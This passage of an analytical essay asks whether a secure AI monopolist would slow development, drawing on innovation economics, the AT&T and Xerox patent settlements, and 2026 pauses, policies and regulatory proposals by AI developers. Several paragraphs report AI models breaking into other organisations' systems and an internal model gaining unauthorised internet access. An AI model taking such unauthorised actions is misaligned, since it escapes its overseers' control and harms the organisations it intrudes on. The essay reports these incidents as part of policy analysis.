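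Later studies have been less favourable. Hashmi (2013), in *The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found that more competition went with slightly less innovation among American manufacturers. He suggests that the British result differed because British companies were more evenly matched, though differences in the data could also explain it. Correa (2011), in *Innovation and competition*, reported that the original relationship does not hold up. *An inverted-U relationship using Japanese industry data* found the same shape for 1964 to 2006 as a whole, but the result became fragile once the curve could differ between decades and industries. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the original paper because he had several concerns about it (Gelman 2025). He still found an inverted U, but it was sensitive to the assumption that every industry follows the same curve.

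These results give only weak support to the idea that a secure company goes slowly. They compare industries with somewhat higher or lower profit margins, and none of those industries has anything like a sole controller of AI. It would be unwise to extend a curve whose shape is disputed to a case so far outside the data.

The American telephone company AT&T was much closer to a secure monopoly. With its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, it controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities in 1956 and made over 90% of the equipment. It was also very inventive. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) recounts that its research laboratory had 6,000 employees in 1950 and invented the transistor and the solar cell. The Bell System filed about 1% of all American patents each year. But it was slower to use the inventions it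 controlled. A government investigation in 1934 found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them.

A legal settlement in 1956 forced Bell to let anyone use its 7,820 existing patents for free and barred it from entering industries outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues compared how often other companies built on these patents and on similar patents that Bell did not own. Over the next five years, the settlement increased this follow-on innovation by 17%. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% among large, old companies. Bell's own work on these inventions declined, but by less than other companies' work increased.

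None of the increase was in telecommunications. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors had the technology but no customers. The version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

A similar settlement with the photocopier company Xerox in 1975 had the opposite result. Competitors could use any three of its copier patents free and the rest for at most 1.5% of their sales (Gilbert, 2019). Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) summarises research by its economist Robin Mamrak, who found a significant rise in copier innovation afterwards. Most of it came from Japanese companies, which made small, cheap desktop copiers for customers whom Xerox had barely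 served. Patents had been the main obstacle for these companies, whereas Bell's competitors also faced its control of the customers.

Both studies show what outsiders could do with a monopolist's inventions, but they do not measure how fast the monopolist would have moved if left alone. Still, Bell's unused patents suggest that a secure controller might do research quickly but turn the results into products slowly, especially outside its main business.

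### How an AI monopoly could differ

Few of these institutions were as secure as the controller in the argument from weak motivation. The United States expected to lose its nuclear monopoly, the tsar and the Austrian emperor feared revolution, and Bell faced a government lawsuit to break it up. The Ming court and NASA after 1969 had the least to fear from competitors, and both cut back. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly when both involve large, expensive expeditions.

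Keeping a programme going also used to take sustained effort. When scientists left Los Alamos after the war, work on better bombs slowed, although nobody had decided to slow it. When Congress cut NASA's budget, the agency built fewer rockets. A controller that lost interest could let a programme shrink by failing to fund it or to replace the people who left.

None of these institutions controlled a technology that could do research itself. If advanced AI could do most of the work of improving AI, a controller would need far fewer people and could continue with little political support. Boredom or neglect would then slow the research much less, and to stop it the controller would have to decide to do so and make sure it didn't resume.

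A leader that paused would also give up more progress each month than any earlier monopolist would have, and a rival with similar AI could catch up sooner. The American government misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years. If AI can improve itself, a leader that misjudged its rival's progress by a few months might lose its lead.

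## What have AI developers and governments done?

AI developers slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, and most of these delays were meant to last weeks or months. These developers all had close rivals, so they had much less freedom to slow down than the secure controller in the argument from weak motivation.

| When | What the company held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of its Mythos model | It considered Mythos too dangerous for the public | Four months |
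| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | A security incident | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Another security incident | Until it trusted its new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns | Past the planned October date |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks |
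| November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | Until detection improves |
| November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to build the next | Fear that AI will improve itself too fast | 14 days per model |

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, when the model learns from a large body of data.

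### From a promise to short pauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would stop developing more capable AI if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this promise for times when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic might still have to stop if it were far ahead, but the leading developers are usually close together, so the exception could apply most of the time.

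Anthropic was nevertheless holding back the release of Mythos in the same months. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the company's record by citing this four-month delay and its refusal to serve firms under Chinese control. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of the company, quotes him as writing that the delay probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic continued to sell other models during the delay.

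In July, employees of AI companies also pressed for a slower pace in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei later used the same phrase for his own proposals.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error) for models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

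Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI stopped again in September after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet. This time the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried that the model would act without authorisation.

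OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI later said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, which is plausible, although it gave no figure.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Amodei had argued against a race between companies before, but in September he called for the whole industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation. The second was the incident that led to OpenAI's August pause. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents that was just as badly aligned but more capable could do hundreds of billions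 of dollars of damage.

He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when activists and researchers first called for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them could have taught researchers little about the dangers of later systems. He compared this to trying to understand human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

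This is close to Bostrom's advice to approach AGI quickly and save the delay for the end, when safety work achieves most. Both depend on developers recognising when to slow down. Amodei thought the time had come, even though AI still could not build its successors by itself.

He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so they could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law might otherwise prevent this. The United States and its allies would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments such as China's. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others.

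Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed frontier AI development needed to be paced and that he supported independent evaluation, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Agreeing was easier for him than it would have been earlier in the year, because OpenAI already had to slow down for its own reasons.

The evaluators have given outsiders some useful information. In November, the research organisation METR published the results of its work inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). About 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second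 Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced a longer list of measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

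Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better. It delayed full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Customers could still use the models already on sale, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

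Anthropic moved some of its resources from capability to safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already switched to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than a hundred others, including senior leaders, were joining them. Anthropic also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A company might give up some of its lead over competitors to do this kind of work, but the work also helps it sell AI, since customers want a supplier whose systems are hard to break into.

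Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but it can use it for research on alignment and security. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer and to let a qualified agency extend it.

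The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement from running out of control, in which each model helps to build a better one in less time than the last. If developers have to wait before using each new model to help build the next, this process cannot speed up indefinitely. Even if building the next model took no time at all, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow between four and six.

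A 14-day wait has little effect at present and would matter most if AI research became almost fully automatic. It would lengthen a four-month model generation by about 11%, but would double one that AI had shortened to two weeks. The actual slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because the previous model can keep doing research during the wait.

Enforcing the rule could be difficult. An experiment may make a model both easier to control and more capable, and Anthropic decides for itself which experiments count as safety work. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei did not promise to publish a record of how the company uses a new model during the 14 days. Anthropic could also abandon the rule. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

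### Six weeks and a lead of a few months

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over American rivals, and between 12% and 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers.

Leads this short are hard to measure. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind closed ones. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this estimate is hard to reconcile with the one that puts Chinese developers six to twelve months behind, unless the two compare different models or abilities. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Amodei understates the American lead. Companies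 also have unreleased models, so if Anthropic keeps its best work private, anyone who compares products will underestimate its lead.

On 18 November, less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement, Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google claimed Neon ranked first on an index of AI coding agents. The release shows that Anthropic had a strong competitor that was not publicly slowing down. It does not show that Google sped up in response to Anthropic's delay, because Google must have trained Neon before it could have known much about the delay.

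The amount of progress lost to a delay also depends on how fast the company would otherwise have advanced. If METR is right that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, losing six weeks of progress in late 2026 was equivalent to losing about twelve weeks in 2025, or 8 to 18 weeks across METR's range. But Anthropic lost less than six weeks of progress overall, because it delayed only pretraining and could still improve its existing models by other means.

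The six-week pause in pretraining may not have delayed Anthropic much. One reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and was using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out because they never saw the original schedule. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

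The best evidence for a real delay is that Anthropic had disclosed it earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company told investors about it in the prospectus for its share offering, published on 26 October. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect against theft of its weights. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches, which doubts most of Amodei's claims, accepts that the company probably rescheduled something.

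On Bostrom's assumption that safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, a six-week delay would lower a launch risk of 50% to about 49.4%. On his schedule of fast early progress, the risk would fall to about 44%. Both figures rest on assumptions, but they suggest that a delay this short is useful mainly if Anthropic has identified urgent problems that it can fix quickly. These may include security holes, but probably not the problem of understanding a superintelligent system's goals.

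### A limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, OpenAI also proposed limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that society should decide how much more intelligent than people AI may become. They want to continue building smarter AI, but they fear that people might lose control over a system far beyond their understanding, even if its goals were perfectly aligned with human goals. The limit could rise as safety methods improved or people became more capable.

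They also propose requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main requirement for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* links this to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. The essay called for shared measures of AI progress and monitoring.

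OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. Let p be the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Its perplexity is

e^(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable, and Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ.

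A rule could, for example, bar any company from training a model with a perplexity below 5 on an agreed set of texts until it has shown that it can monitor that model. This rule would be definite, but a model's score depends on which texts it has to predict, and a company could make a model much better at science or hacking in later training without improving its score. The score also does not measure how a model compares with a person, which is what the proposed limit is about. OpenAI accepts that other tests would be needed alongside it.

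OpenAI has not yet set a threshold or a timetable, or named a body to enforce the limit. It has decided to publish its perplexity results over time, although competitors might learn from them. Altman and Brockman wrote that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they think every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

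Such a commitment depends on who judges whether people are still in control. OpenAI could intend to keep the commitment and still misjudge the danger, especially if a rival were about to overtake it. Amodei similarly promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can do so, or why the company would notice if it were wrong.

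### What governments have done

The American government has mostly declined to slow AI down. In September, President Trump said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. He has argued that strict rules could hold back American progress and let China catch up, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. He is reasoning as a leader who expects to lose his lead if he pauses, so his argument doesn't show what he would do if China were ten years behind.

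The US government can intervene in particular cases. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* lists a White House pause on AI deployment among the events of one week in 2026.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and accept outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it but said it was not enough, because a single company that abandoned its promises could endanger everyone.

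The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks about advanced AI. If one country's AI caused serious damage in the other, the channel could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The agreement does not commit either government to delay anything. The inspections and coordinated suspension of training that Bostrom suggests would require much more trust.

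Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while making it harder for China to compete. He asks Congress to block shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese developers from using American data centres remotely. He argues that a longer lead would allow American companies to develop AI more carefully.

That may be right, but the race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how export controls could backfire. In their model, the highest safety level a leader can reach is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, that level is 0.5. If export controls increased the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.9, it would fall to about 0.44. Nobody knows how export controls affect either number. The argument for them also depends on American companies spending the extra time on safety rather than on racing one another.

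In the United States, individual states have passed most of the rules on AI so far. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further in most areas. It would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before they start training it, use it internally or release it. A government agency could block training or use if a model passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. He has not proposed values for these thresholds.

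If Congress passed such a law, the state would take over part of the decision about pace from the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a reasonable concern about any regulator with wide discretion, and it resembles Bostrom's fear of a moratorium that never ends. But companies with wide discretion also need outside restraint, as Amodei acknowledged when he wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

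### Why the companies slowed down

The simplest explanation is that the people in charge were worried about safety. If so, we would expect them to accept losing time and money, to take some steps before anyone was watching, and to use the time well. Much of what the companies did fits this explanation. Anthropic gave up part of its lead with Mythos, delayed pretraining before saying so publicly, and moved capability researchers to safety work. OpenAI stopped training its best models when a rival had just released a new one. But worry about safety doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days when Amodei thinks 60 to 90 would be appropriate.

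A company that fears lawsuits would be most careful about what it sells, since customers and people harmed by customers are the most likely to sue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic warned investors it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Fear of such lawsuits could help explain why the company stopped releasing new models until it could detect misuse. It is a weaker explanation for delaying pretraining, although a company might also worry about being blamed for what thieves did with a stolen model.

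Amodei wrote that obeying new AI regulations should not excuse a company from paying for harm it could have prevented with reasonable care. A company that mainly feared liability would also want a law to protect it, so his position is evidence against the liability explanation, unless Anthropic tells legislators something different.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been circulating a different bill in Congress, and the draft became public in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a model, and only to prevent an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the draft was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced. After the criticism,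 an Anthropic official promised to revise the provision on state laws.

Perhaps the companies hope for regulation that also binds their rivals, which would explain why Anthropic adopted a short wait and asked Congress to impose a long one on everybody. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not limit the pace of frontier development by itself and wanted the whole industry to do so. In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every competitor did the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as a promise it would never have to keep.

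This motive is compatible with sincere concern. Someone who wants everyone to be safer, but would lose the race by being cautious alone, has good reason to ask for a rule and to avoid going much further without one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this by supposing AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If those numbers were right, even a small chance of being overtaken could outweigh the safety gained by waiting.

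A cynical version of the explanation is that regulation would protect large companies from small ones. Amodei's law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most small companies would escape it. But Tech Trenches argues that a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and accept the same waits with far less money. Established companies would benefit whether or not this is the law's purpose.

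The publicity explanation is based on timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, and Amodei published his essay eleven days later. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches observes that the company's warnings in 2026 repeatedly coincided with product launches or fundraising.

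The coincidence is less striking than it looks, because all but five days between 22 September and 30 November fell within two weeks of a launch, the prospectus or the listing. The rise in the share price is also hard to interpret, because a major index added the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. If Anthropic had wanted the delay to help sell the offering, celebrating it before 19 November would have made more sense. Instead, the company listed the delay among the risks and warned that safety measures could leave it behind its competitors.

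Publicity may still explain how Amodei presented the delay, and why a six-week postponement became the centre of a political campaign when four months without Mythos received less attention. Recruitment is another possible benefit. He writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the same practice.

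These motives probably operate together. Concern for safety seems necessary to explain the Mythos delay and the movement of staff, while the wish to bind rivals best explains why the voluntary measures are so much weaker than the proposed law. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident that would make a company stop whether it feared for humanity, its customers or its reputation, so the motive for it is harder to identify.

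### Would a company with a secure lead do the same?

Companies that accept some delay when a rival is only months behind might accept much more if they had no rival behind them. Both Anthropic's scaling policy and Amodei's argument for export controls imply this. But both describe what a company would do with a longer lead, and companies often find new uses for an advantage once they have it.

A company with no competitors would be under less commercial pressure to release new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. In a competitive market, a company that stops releasing models soon loses customers to rivals with better ones. Without rivals, it could keep selling its old model because customers would have no alternative.

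Some pressure would remain even then. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not it trains anything. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. A controller that had borrowed or promised large sums to win the race might therefore keep hurrying afterwards to pay them. But according to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders have enough voting power to run the company for a long time, so investors could not easily force them to speed up.

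Rivalry also gives companies reasons to be careful. Amodei hopes that competition for staff and customers will reward safe behaviour and lead other developers to copy it. A company in secure control of advanced AI would have less need to impress recruits or reassure customers. It would also have no rivals to restrain through regulation or to set an example for by delaying. A secure lead should slow down a company that is careful mainly out of concern for safety, but it could speed up one that is careful mainly to protect its reputation or get rivals regulated.

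Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause suggest that he would not wait indefinitely. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. A secure lead would remove only the first reason. The benefits matter to him personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and he has survived cancer himself. His concern for people who need new treatments resembles the person-affecting case for an early launch.

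OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman favour, at least in principle, a competitive industry in which many companies succeed and none has a secure lead, partly to avoid a concentration of power. In such an industry, no single developer could take ten years over a decision, so any long delay would have to come from an agreement or a government.

The closest thing to a test of whether a leading developer would slow down is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos when Amodei thought the company was several months ahead. Anthropic gave up sales and part of its advantage, which a company interested only in winning would be unlikely to do. But it kept developing other models while it withheld the finished one from the public. Someone in secure control of advanced AI could also withhold finished models while developing new ones, and could do so for much longer.

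In 2026, developers were deciding whether to train or release a model that month or a few months later. None of these decisions concerned the growth of industry or the settlement of space, and developers were still far from satisfying the wants of their investors, their customers or themselves. Their behaviour is therefore useful evidence about how a controller weighs safety against competition, but it provides very little evidence about whether people who already had everything they needed would still want more.
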